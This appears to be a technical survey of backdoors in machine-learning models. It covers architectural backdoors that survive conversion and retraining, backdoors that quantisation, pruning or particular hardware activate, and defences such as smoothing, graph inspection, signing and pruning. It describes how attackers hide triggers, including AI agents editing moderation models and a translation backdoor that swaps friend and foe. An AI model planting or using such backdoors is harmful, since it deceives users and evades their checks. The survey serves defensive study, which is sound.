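Randomised evaluation leaves the model as it is and changes how the client uses it. For each input, the client adds random noise several times, runs the model on the noisy copies and averages the answers. Let h_σ(x) be the average answer around x when the noise has standard deviation σ. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the 2022 paper gives the bound:

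|h_σ(x) − h_σ(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) × ‖x − x′‖.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and e√2 is about 3.84. If the backdoor moves an input by a distance of 1 and the client chooses σ = 20, the averaged answer can change by at most about 0.19, which is too little to turn a clear rejection into an approval.

This guarantee holds even if the model is untrusted, but it depends on knowing how far the backdoor moves the input. An attacker who knew that σ was 20 could use a change of size 10, for which the bound is 1.92, nearly the full range of answers. Increasing σ restores the protection but makes genuine inputs harder to tell apart, so the model becomes less accurate and, with enough noise, useless.

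Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe another weakness of averaging. It works only if the model is right about most inputs near the one in question, but a malicious trainer can make the model wrong about all of them. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and its maker has secretly blacklisted certain people. If the model flags every return that resembles a blacklisted person's, averaging over similar returns gives the same wrong answer. So few real taxpayers file returns that similar that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

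### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The 2024 paper offers a defence that avoids this problem by querying the model far from the suspicious input. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them and does no harm if your hands are already clean.

The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some fixed value, so that sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, and it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, you pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, then use it again to add the two results, which cancels out the u. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the process with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, even if you don't know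 which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number, in cases where the correct answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To check a suspicious input x*, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it. Each one, taken alone, is a typical random input, so a model with good average accuracy is probably right about both. The defender draws a straight line through the two predictions, reads off its value at x*, repeats this with other pairs and takes the median as the prediction for x*. An attacker who corrupts the model's predictions near x* has little influence on the result.

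The defender needs no weights or labelled data for this, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input values. But small errors grow because x* is usually far from the points that determine the line. In the basic theorem, the final error can be as large as the model's typical error multiplied by 20 times the number of input values. If a model has ten input values and its predictions are usually within £1 of the truth, the theorem would guarantee only that the cleaned prediction is within £200. A refined version reduces this growth if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

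The paper has similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, the defender gets a complete clean model instead of one corrected answer at a time. For some of these functions, cleaning the model this way is faster than the best known way of training a new one.

All of these guarantees require the true answers to follow a simple known pattern, and in the linear and polynomial cases the inputs must also be spread evenly over a known region. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but often has to assume that the pattern holds. Loan applications are not spread evenly, and nobody has found a comparable pattern for a language model's answers. The authors call their results preliminary and prove that no method of this kind can work for every distribution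 of data.

### Checking each input as it arrives

The 2022 theorems concern a tester who has a model but no triggered input. A defender who watches a model in use has an easier task, because an attacker has to submit the triggered input to benefit from it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
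2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from it on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the original and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, and the defender could only guess.

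With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning is at best about 1 − (VC dimension × ε), up to a constant factor, and never less than one half. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender fails only about once in 1,000 games if the backdoor affects one input in a million, but may do no better than a coin toss if it affects one input in 1,000. Rare triggers are therefore easier to recognise in this game, although they are hard to find by testing.

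To check a suspicious input, the defender learns several copies of the function from random samples of the model's answers. The backdoor affects so few inputs that the samples are unlikely to include any of them, so each copy tends to behave like the original function. The defender flags the input if the model's answer differs from the majority vote of the copies. Christiano and colleagues proved that this works efficiently for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

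A much faster method works for decision trees. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final answer. If the inputs are evenly distributed, each extra question halves the share of inputs that follow the same path, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million would reach an endpoint after 30 or more questions. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that needs too many.

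General computer programs are harder to defend. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against backdoors in Boolean circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for every network. But the attacker in the proof uses scrambled programs, which ordinary training does not produce, so a defence that works for normally trained networks may still exist. Christiano and colleagues could not settle whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with only a few layers.

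## What survives when a model changes file format

If f is the original model and g the converted one, a perfect format conversion means:

g(x) = f(x) for every input x.

This includes inputs that contain a trigger, so reserialising a model is not a way to clean it.

Malicious code attached to a model file, unlike a backdoor in the weights, is not part of the function the model computes. Saving the weights in the safetensors format leaves the code out because the format has nowhere to store it.

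ONNX, an open standard for moving models between software frameworks, stores a model's computational graph as well as its weights. An attacker can therefore put a backdoor in the graph by adding operations that check each input for the trigger, without changing what the model has learned. Researchers call this an architectural backdoor. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) points out that a graph format excludes arbitrary code because it limits a model to supported operations. The backdoors in the paper use only those operations, so they survive conversion to such a format.

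### HiddenLayer's comparison of two backdoors

Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, compared a backdoor in the model's graph with one learned by fine-tuning. They ran the test for their employer, HiddenLayer, which sells model security, and the article ends with the company's scanner detecting the graph backdoor.

The test model was a small image classifier that decides whether a security camera picture contains a person. The backdoor was meant to make it answer "no person" when the picture had a red square in the top left corner. The researchers built the graph backdoor in PyTorch, a framework for training models, and converted the model to ONNX. The backdoor still worked on every test picture with the red square. They then converted the ONNX file to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for running models quickly on its chips, and report that the backdoor remained fully functional.

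To imitate a customer who adapts a downloaded model, they also fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean pictures:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Planted answer when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Backdoor in the graph | 76.77% | 100% |
| The same after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Backdoor learned by fine-tuning | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| The same after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

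Ring and Divyanshu's figures suggest that clean fine-tuning removed the learned backdoor completely, though they write that it more than halved the backdoor's effectiveness. The original model already gave the planted answer for 36.16% of the pictures with the trigger, presumably because it often misses people, and the fine-tuned model did so slightly less often.

The learned backdoor was a weak one, however. It lowered clean accuracy by more than nine points, which an ordinary test could have revealed, and it failed on a quarter of the pictures with the trigger. In the BadNets experiments, a learned backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish traffic signs.

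The test also didn't measure how well a learned backdoor survives conversion, because the researchers converted only the graph backdoor. A faithful conversion would have preserved both. The difference they measured is in how well each backdoor resists further training.

### Retraining from scratch

Academic researchers had already shown that an architectural backdoor can survive much more than a short round of fine-tuning. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared such a backdoor with two in the weights, one made by poisoning data, as in BadNets, and the other by editing the weights by hand. All three worked more than 90% of the time when the attacker handed over the model.

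The defender then kept each model's architecture, replaced all its weights with random numbers and trained it to recognise faces. Both backdoors in the weights disappeared. When the trigger was present, the architectural one still reduced the model's accuracy to chance, about an eighth of its normal level. In a milder test, the defender fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data, the poisoned one faded slowly, and the architectural one remained.

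The reason is that training changes only the weights. Let w stand for the weights, and let d(x) be 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. A model with an ideal architectural backdoor then computes:

g(x) = t(x) if d(x) = 1, and g(x) = f(x; w) if d(x) = 0.

Retraining replaces w, but the trigger check d contains no weights, so it stays the same.

The 2022 backdoor fell short of this ideal. It could make the model give wrong answers, but the attacker could not choose which ones, and it slightly lowered accuracy on clean inputs. Its check also reacted faintly to some ordinary images, so training could cancel it out.

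Langford and colleagues removed these weaknesses. All twelve designs they tested had a 100% attack success rate and no loss of clean accuracy. When they trained models with and without a backdoor from the same random starting point, the finished weights were identical bit for bit, so comparing weights, as the *SilentCall* audit did, would not reveal the backdoor. The backdoored models ran slower, typically by about 5%, but a user would need a clean copy to notice.

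A defender can remove such a backdoor by discarding the graph and loading the weights into a trusted copy of the architecture. This leaves out the added operations, just as converting to safetensors leaves out malicious code. This method doesn't help against a backdoor in the weights.

Langford and colleagues also tried putting small trainable layers before and after a suspect model. These layers distort the input, so a check for an exact pattern may no longer detect it. They found that this disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy, though they describe the backdoors as only partly disabled.

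### Inspecting the graph

In HiddenLayer's example, the clean ONNX graph was a single path from input to answer, while the backdoored one had extra branches that were easy to see in a diagram. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, recommends automating this comparison. A program checks the exported graph against the intended architecture and reports additional layers, unexpected gates and routes that bypass the normal calculation. This check requires few resources and catches obvious additions, but it often misses logic that an attacker has spread through the model. It also needs an accurate record of the intended architecture.

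A mismatch between a graph and that record needs an explanation but doesn't prove tampering, because a graph nobody has tampered with may also differ from the record. Langford and colleagues found that widely used versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, differ from the published design and from one another. Software that prepares a model for use also merges operations to save time. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 becomes 0.1x + 0.2, which has two operations instead of four.

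Unexpected branches are also ambiguous evidence of a backdoor, because many modern networks have branches for good reasons. Langford and colleagues show that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor. According to a survey by Childress and colleagues, a commercial scanner has labelled several public ONNX and TensorFlow files as containing architectural backdoors, including one called SoccerTwos. Nobody has publicly shown that a trigger activates any of them, so the survey treats them as suspicious rather than confirmed.

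An inspector can narrow the search if the user is going to retrain the model. The attacker doesn't know what the inner layers will compute after retraining, so the trigger check has to read something whose meaning doesn't depend on the weights. Langford and colleagues list the raw input, the final output and any layers that training leaves fixed. The inspector can trace where the graph uses these and ignore much of the rest. This shortcut doesn't apply to a ready-made model, because an attacker who supplies finished weights knows what the inner layers compute.

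Reading the code that defines the architecture is less reliable. Langford and colleagues gave 11 students and researchers two minutes to review each model and told them it might contain a backdoor. The participants found the backdoor in about 37% of reviews of backdoored models and suspected a harmless component in 40% of reviews of clean ones.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues repeated the exercise with 14 practitioners and two larger models that process both images and text. Each participant compared a clean and a backdoored version of both models for 15 minutes without any warning. Nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version of each model. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors. Both studies were small and had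 tight time limits, but participants in the later study had an easier task than a real reviewer would, because they received only the files in question instead of a whole repository.

Software can sometimes prove that a graph has a particular property. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) studies servers that process several users' requests together in a batch. A backdoor in the graph could let one user read or change another's answer. The paper's checker numbers the users and follows every value through the graph, recording the lowest and highest numbers among the users whose input could have affected it. If only user 3 could have affected a value, both numbers are 3. If users 3 and 7 could both have affected it, the numbers are 3 and 7. The checker raises an alarm if a value with two different numbers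 reaches anyone's answer.

The checker was run on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were free of such leaks and found leaks in 269, all apparently accidental. It was inconclusive for the other 1,050. The method needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph, and each proof holds only for the input size tested.

The proof also covers only leaks between users. HiddenLayer's red-square backdoor would pass, because each answer depends only on that user's picture. Inspecting the graph cannot rule out a backdoor in the weights either, since the backdoored BadNets models had exactly the architecture their users expected.

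### Comparing outputs before and after conversion

Developers often check a conversion by comparing the outputs of the original and converted models on the same inputs. PyTorch's *onnx verification* page documents a tool for this. The check is useful because converters make mistakes. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports test models that converted without an error message but behaved differently from the originals.

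Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards for comparing the two versions of a model. The strictest requires both versions to produce exactly the same numbers for every input. A weaker standard requires only the same final decision for every input. Since nobody can test every input, developers in practice settle for the third, which requires the same decisions on a sample of inputs.

The team tested three image classifiers on two kinds of hardware using three compilers, which are programs that turn a model into fast code for a particular chip. In all 18 combinations, the output numbers differed by less than one part in a million, and the decisions on 100 random test images were the same. With only 100 images tested, decisions could still differ on up to about 3% of similar images.

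If the original model has a backdoor, a faithfully converted copy will match its outputs on every input, including those with the trigger. Matching outputs are therefore evidence that the conversion worked, but they don't indicate whether the model has a backdoor.

The comparison can also miss a backdoor that was not active in the original. Childress and colleagues describe attacks in which a compromised export tool or compiler adds the backdoor, so the source code looks clean and only the finished file contains it. The two versions then behave differently only on inputs with the trigger, which the test set lacks. Chen and colleagues showed that even an official, unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor. In their models, the trigger had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the original models, and decisions on ordinary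 inputs were the same before and after compilation. Such an attack exploits tiny rounding differences, so it is an exception to the rule that conversion leaves behaviour unchanged.

Both attacks are reasons to inspect the file that will run. Langford and colleagues likewise advise checking the graph once optimisation is complete, although optimised graphs are harder to read.

### Signatures and records of origin

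Küchler and colleagues consider redistribution the main risk, because outsiders often convert popular models and upload the results. Publishers can sign their files digitally so that users can recognise an altered copy. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, provides a tool that can sign models of any size and format. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

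A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since the key's owner signed it, but not that the model is clean. A dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model, and an honest one can sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned. HiddenLayer, which has a commercial interest in scanning, describes signing and scanning as complementary because signing protects the model's delivery and scanning examines its contents.

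Converting a model changes the file's bytes, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever converts the model has to sign the new file, and that signature identifies only the converter. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, sets out three levels of signing. The basic level protects a single file. The next links a model's signature to those of the models and other components it came from, so a user can trace a converted file back to its source. The most advanced adds structured statements about the model that software can check against an organisation's rules.

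When OpenSSF (2025) announced its signing specification, it had yet to add details such as training data sources and the hardware used. A complete chain of signatures could therefore identify everyone who had handled a model without showing what data it was trained on.

A user who can get the signed original can convert it themselves instead of downloading a stranger's conversion. This avoids anything the stranger might have added, but keeps any backdoor in the original.

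## Backdoors that survive compression and backdoors that compression activates

Format conversion keeps a model's weights as they are, but quantisation and pruning change them. Researchers have reported that a backdoor working in the original model often survives these forms of compression. In other experiments, the trigger had no effect until the model was compressed, so compression activated the backdoor. A scan of the original model can find the first kind of backdoor, but has much less to detect with the second.

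### A rounding example

In its simplest form, quantisation replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

ŵ = s × round(w / s).

Full precision usually means 32 bits per weight, or 16 for many language models. The INT8 format uses 8 bits, which allow 256 different values, and INT4 uses 4.

Suppose a tiny classifier multiplies its three inputs by the weights 0.43, −0.28 and 0.11, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Rounding the weights with a step size of 0.1 gives 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1.

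| Inputs | Score before rounding | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.69 (yes) | 0.60 (yes) |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.37 (yes) | 0.30 (yes) |
| 2, 3, 0 | 0.02 (yes) | −0.10 (no) |

Every score changes, but only the third answer is different, because its score was close to zero. A well-trained network makes most of its decisions by a wider margin, so careful quantisation alters few of them. For the same reason, small rounding errors are unlikely to stop a backdoor whose trigger pushes the model firmly towards the target behaviour.

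### Survival in two image classifiers

*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) measured backdoor survival in two ResNet-18 image classifiers. One recognised ten classes of everyday objects, and the other recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign. In both, the trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. The last column shows whether Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, found the backdoor.

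| Classifier | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Full | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detected |
| Objects | INT8 | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed |
| Objects | INT4 | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed |
| Traffic signs | Full | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detected |
| Traffic signs | INT8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed |
| Traffic signs | INT4 | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detected |

The attack success rate stayed above 90% in every setting and above 99% at INT8. INT4 reduced the object classifier's ordinary accuracy far more than it reduced the attack success rate, but the resulting model misclassified almost half its images, and nobody would knowingly deploy a model with that error rate.

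Pandey and Ye report that INT8 quantization reduced the detection rate of all five defences they tested to zero. But four of them (Activation Clustering, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and Fine-Pruning) had already failed at full precision, so the whole drop comes from two detections that Neural Cleanse lost.

Pandey and Ye think the four defences failed because they ran them without tuning the standard settings. The defences may also have failed because they were tested on clean images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in a dataset, and STRIP looks for triggers in individual inputs, but clean images contain neither.

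### Why Neural Cleanse failed at INT8

Neural Cleanse is a method of trigger reconstruction for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any picture to that class. A planted trigger is a shortcut to the attacker's target class, so that class should need an unusually small patch. The detector calculates an anomaly index for each class:

index = (median patch size − patch size for this class) / typical deviation from the median.

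The detector reports a backdoor if any class has an index above 2. In the full-precision object classifier, the target class needed a patch of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1. This gap of 66.5 gives an index above 2 if the typical deviation from the median is below about 33. At INT8, the patch size was 27.9 for all ten classes, so none stood out.

Ten identical sizes suggest that the search failed, not that the backdoor had become harder to see. Neural Cleanse uses gradients to decide how to change its patch. A quantised model often rounds its activations as well as its weights, and this rounding usually erases the effect of a tiny change to a pixel. The gradient is then zero and can't guide the search. For this reason, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) left Neural Cleanse out of their tests of quantised models in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*. Pandey and Ye similarly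 believe that the search settled on the same useless solution for every class.

The INT4 results fit this explanation. Pandey and Ye only simulated INT4. They rounded the weights to 16 values but did the calculations in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps the gradients usable. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier, even though the rounding was much coarser than at INT8. A defender might therefore be able to scan an INT8 model by first converting its weights back to 32-bit numbers, but the study did not test this.

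The study shows that a detector can fail while the backdoor keeps working. It tested only two models, one architecture and one trigger, so it can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't cover language models.

### Mixed results in larger models

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested whether backdoors survive quantisation in models that process both images and text. AI agents had planted the backdoors by directly editing the models' weights. One edited version of ShieldGemma 2, a content-moderation model, kept a 100% attack success rate at both 8 and 4 bits and still worked normally on clean inputs. The other edited moderation models lost their backdoors after quantisation and were no longer useful. For example, one labelled every input "Safe", and another produced malformed output.

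The unedited models worked at both precisions, so quantisation alone did not cause these failures. If a model broke at 8 bits and the official version did not, a user would have good reason to suspect that someone had altered it.

When PaliGemma, a model used to read text in images, was quantised to 4 bits, the backdoor had a 96% success rate, but at 8 bits it no longer activated. Quantisation is therefore an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, and the number of bits is a poor predictor of whether one will survive.

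### Models that pass at full precision and fail when compressed

Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that compression could also activate a backdoor. Before compression, their image classifiers classified pictures with the trigger almost as accurately as clean ones. After 8-bit quantisation, the attack success rate was above 73% for all six combinations of architecture and data set, and above 99% for half of them. Quantisation lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most half a percentage point, so a user who checked only that accuracy would have accepted the compressed models.

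The results with pruning were similar. After the user removed 30% of the model, the average success rate was 89.5% or higher in every combination. Clean accuracy usually fell by no more than 2.3 points, which is normal for pruning.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, found the same effect in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices. None of the nine image classifiers they tested showed a backdoor at full precision, but at INT8 the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time on all of them. In a further test with PyTorch Mobile, the success rate rose from 0.7% to 99.5%. Google's team confirmed that adjusting TensorFlow Lite would not solve the problem, because the problem comes from the general design of quantisation after training.

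This happens because rounding discards information. Ma and colleagues give the example of 10.8 and 11.2, which both become 11. Similarly, a version of the tiny classifier above with weights of 0.36, −0.34 and 0.06 answers "no" to the third input, whereas the original answers "yes". Both sets of weights round to 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, so the two classifiers are identical after quantisation.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) give a general proof in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two models can round to the same quantised model and still behave differently at full precision. One of them can therefore ignore a trigger that the quantised model responds to. No test of the full-precision model can rule this out, because the quantised model has different weights.

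### Success by bit width and by share of weights pruned

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, repeated these experiments with four architectures on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The table gives the average attack success rate at each bit width. The last column is for separate models with backdoors that pruning activates, and gives the lowest of three pruning levels (10%, 20% and 50% of the weights) at which the success rate exceeded 70%.

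| Data set and network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Pruning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 15% | 92% | 78% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 11% | 86% | 89% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 24% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 13% | 13% | 90% | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | 1% | 97% | 94% | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 1% | 98% | 99% | 50% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 1% | 99% | 99% | 10% |
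| Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 | 1% | 73% | 99% | 10% |

A rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 doesn't indicate an active backdoor, because the measure seems to include pictures that already belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of the test set. Most of the 32-bit models therefore showed little or no sign of an active backdoor, but the 24% for ResNet18 suggests that its backdoor was already partly active.

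VGG16 on CIFAR-10 is the exception at 8 bits. Its backdoor had the same success rate there as at full precision and became active only at 4 bits. On Tiny ImageNet, VGG16's success rate at 8 bits averaged 73% but varied greatly between training runs. A tester who examined one 8-bit copy of such a model could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about another.

Pruning 10% of the weights was enough in five of the eight cases. MobileNetV2 needed 50% on both data sets. Evans and Tanner explain that this architecture has many very small weights, which pruning removes first and which have little effect on the model's decisions.

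A third kind of compression, low-rank approximation, had the same effect. It replaces a table of weights with one that takes fewer numbers to describe. Reducing the rank of the last layer from 10 to 8 raised the backdoor's success rate from about 10% to more than 95% in all four CIFAR-10 networks.

The results for language models were less uniform. In RoBERTa, a small model that answers questions about a text, removing 5% of the weights raised the backdoor's success rate from 1% to 99.7% and left clean accuracy unchanged. In the larger Phi-2, the backdoor already worked on 32% of triggered questions before pruning. Removing 20% of the weights raised this to over 99% but cut clean accuracy from 90% to 64.5%. A user would probably have noticed this drop as a sign that something was wrong, since the comparison model, whose backdoor was active at every pruning level, lost only 2.5 points.

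### A limit below which compression cannot change an answer

Evans and Tanner also proved that an answer can change only if the compression alters the weights enough. For a classifier, a change of answer requires:

γ ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖.

γ is the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest, ‖Δθ‖ is the overall size of the change to the weights, and L measures how strongly the scores respond to such changes. If the right-hand side is smaller than γ, the answer stays the same.

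They applied this to one picture and a ResNet18 model with a backdoor that pruning activates. The margin was 2.55. After 10% pruning, the right-hand side was 1.61, which is below the margin, so the answer could not change. At 11% it was 5.40, and the guarantee no longer applied. The answer stayed the same until 17%, so the limit was conservative in this case.

The guarantee covers one input at a time. To rule out a backdoor this way, an auditor would need a picture with the trigger, which auditors usually lack. The researchers also estimated L instead of calculating it exactly, so the practical result is weaker than the theorem.

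### Quantisation as the only condition

In experiments by Dardini and colleagues, quantising the model activates the backdoor, with no trigger needed in the input. They had two translation models, with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, translate invented military messages from English into Ukrainian. At 16 bits, the models never confused friend and foe in the test. After quantisation, they swapped the two in up to 85% of cases, for instance by translating "enemy" as "ally".

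The researchers warn that their artificial messages are more regular than real ones, which may have made the swap easier to plant. They also found that the quantisation method and the type of model, not only the number of bits, affected whether the behaviour appeared. Two 8-bit copies made with different tools may therefore need separate tests.

### The same weights on different hardware

CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a coding agent run from identical weight files on a Mac and an NVIDIA A100 chip. When greeted, the agent opened a calculator program on the Mac but just replied politely on the A100.

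In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) systematically studied this kind of behaviour in three image classifiers on NVIDIA hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different chips use different orders. In one calculation whose correct answer was 1, an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

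Such a difference changes a classifier's answer only when two classes have almost equal scores. Möller and colleagues altered models so that this was true for one chosen picture. The models then gave different answers for that picture on different chips in at least 94% of attempts for every pairing but one. The exception was a ResNet model on two A100 configurations that produced exactly the same numbers. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

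These backdoors are much narrower than the others in this section, because each one affects a particular picture rather than every picture with a certain pattern. The attack became ineffective when the researchers tried to include five pictures. An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss such a backdoor, even on the right chip, unless the test included the chosen picture.

Running the models at mixed precision lowered the attack success rate to between 10% and 25%. Changing the number of images the chip processed together stopped some backdoors but barely affected others. A single step of fine-tuning on clean images was far more reliable. About 6% of the backdoors survived it in one architecture, and almost none did in the other two.

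### Testing the version that will run

Tian and colleagues compare the problem to a long-known security fault in which something changes between being checked and being used. They advise testing a model in the form in which it will run. For a quantised model, that means testing the exact file, at the precision and on the hardware its users will have. The test should also cover the quantisation settings, because some methods use sample pictures to decide how to round activations. When Tian and colleagues used pictures unlike the training data, their attack's success rate fell noticeably but stayed above 56%.

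Getting a signed original and compressing it yourself doesn't avoid the danger, because your own compression would activate the backdoor.

Testing the final version is sometimes enough. The faulty translations need no trigger, so a tester who gave the quantised model military messages and checked the words for friend and foe would find the problem quickly. An overall score for translation quality might not reveal it, because most of each sentence would still be correct.

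If the compressed model also needs a trigger, the tester still has to find the backdoor, and detectors have had mixed results. Tian and colleagues ran MNTD, a classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones, on their compressed CIFAR-10 models, and ran Neural Cleanse on only the pruned ones. MNTD had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine comparisons, and Neural Cleanse reached at least 0.78 in five of six. Both scored lowest in the same comparison, where MNTD reached 0.68 and Neural Cleanse scored 0.18, worse than guessing. Each comparison involved only five backdoored models and ten clean ones.

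Ma and colleagues had less success. Neural Cleanse flagged only four of their nine quantised models, and MNTD did not detect the backdoors. They suggest that MNTD failed because it relies on the model's output scores, which quantisation had turned into whole numbers from −128 to 127.

They also tested a backdoor that responds to its trigger only in pictures of certain classes. Its success rate in the quantised model was 97.5%, but all four detectors they tried missed it. A detector can therefore miss an active backdoor even when it is testing the right file.

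Detectors can also mistake clean models for backdoored ones. At the usual threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged six of ten clean traffic-sign classifiers in one of Tian and colleagues' tests at full precision.

Pandey and Ye's recommendation to run detectors before quantisation seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but both are right about the cases they studied. A detector that relies on gradients may work only on the full-precision model, while a backdoor that compression activates may be visible only in the compressed one. An auditor who can't tell in advance which kind to expect has to scan both. A model offered in three quantised versions for four kinds of hardware has 12 combinations to test. Ma and colleagues expect users to prefer a single inspection of the full-precision model, and backdoors that compression activates exploit this preference.

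A user can also try to disrupt a dormant backdoor by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this changed some rounded weights by one step, such as from 54 to 53 or 55, which sharply reduced the attack success rate with little effect on clean accuracy. But they tried it on only two models, and somewhat more noise brought the backdoor back. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they can't directly tell whether they added the right amount of noise.

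## Pruning as a way to remove a backdoor

A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor. If the backdoor works through units that are inactive on clean inputs, as in the BadNets traffic-sign detector, removing those units should disable it with little loss of accuracy.

### Fine-Pruning

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a defence on this idea and tested it on three backdoored networks. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech network labelled each spoken digit as the next one up when the recording contained a particular noise. A traffic-sign network misread signs with a Post-it note on them.

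To prune a network, the defender runs it on clean inputs and records the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer, which detects patterns in the input. The defender then removes units one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean inputs falls too far.

Liu and colleagues saw three phases. At first nothing changed, because the removed units responded to neither clean inputs nor the trigger. Then, once they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's units, the attack success rate dropped sharply while clean accuracy held steady. Finally, clean accuracy began to fall too. When they stopped at an accuracy loss of about 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

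### Units that serve both the backdoor and the normal task

Suppose a tiny traffic-sign classifier has three units, A, B and C, and calculates the score A − B − 2C. A positive score means a stop sign, and a negative score means a speed-limit sign. The table gives invented activations for two backdoors that make the classifier misread a stop sign with a sticker on it. One backdoor uses C, which is inactive on clean pictures, and the other uses B, which the classifier also needs to recognise speed-limit signs.

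| Picture | A | B | C | Full score | Without C | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 (stop) | 2 (stop) | 3 (stop) |
| Clean speed-limit sign | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 (limit) | −2 (limit) | 1 (stop) |
| Stickered stop sign, backdoor in C | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 (limit) | 2 (stop) | −1 (limit) |
| Stickered stop sign, backdoor in B | 3 | 5 | 0 | −2 (limit) | −2 (limit) | 3 (stop) |

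Removing C disables the backdoor that uses it without harming the classifier, but leaves the backdoor in B intact. Removing B disables that backdoor, but the classifier then mistakes the clean speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

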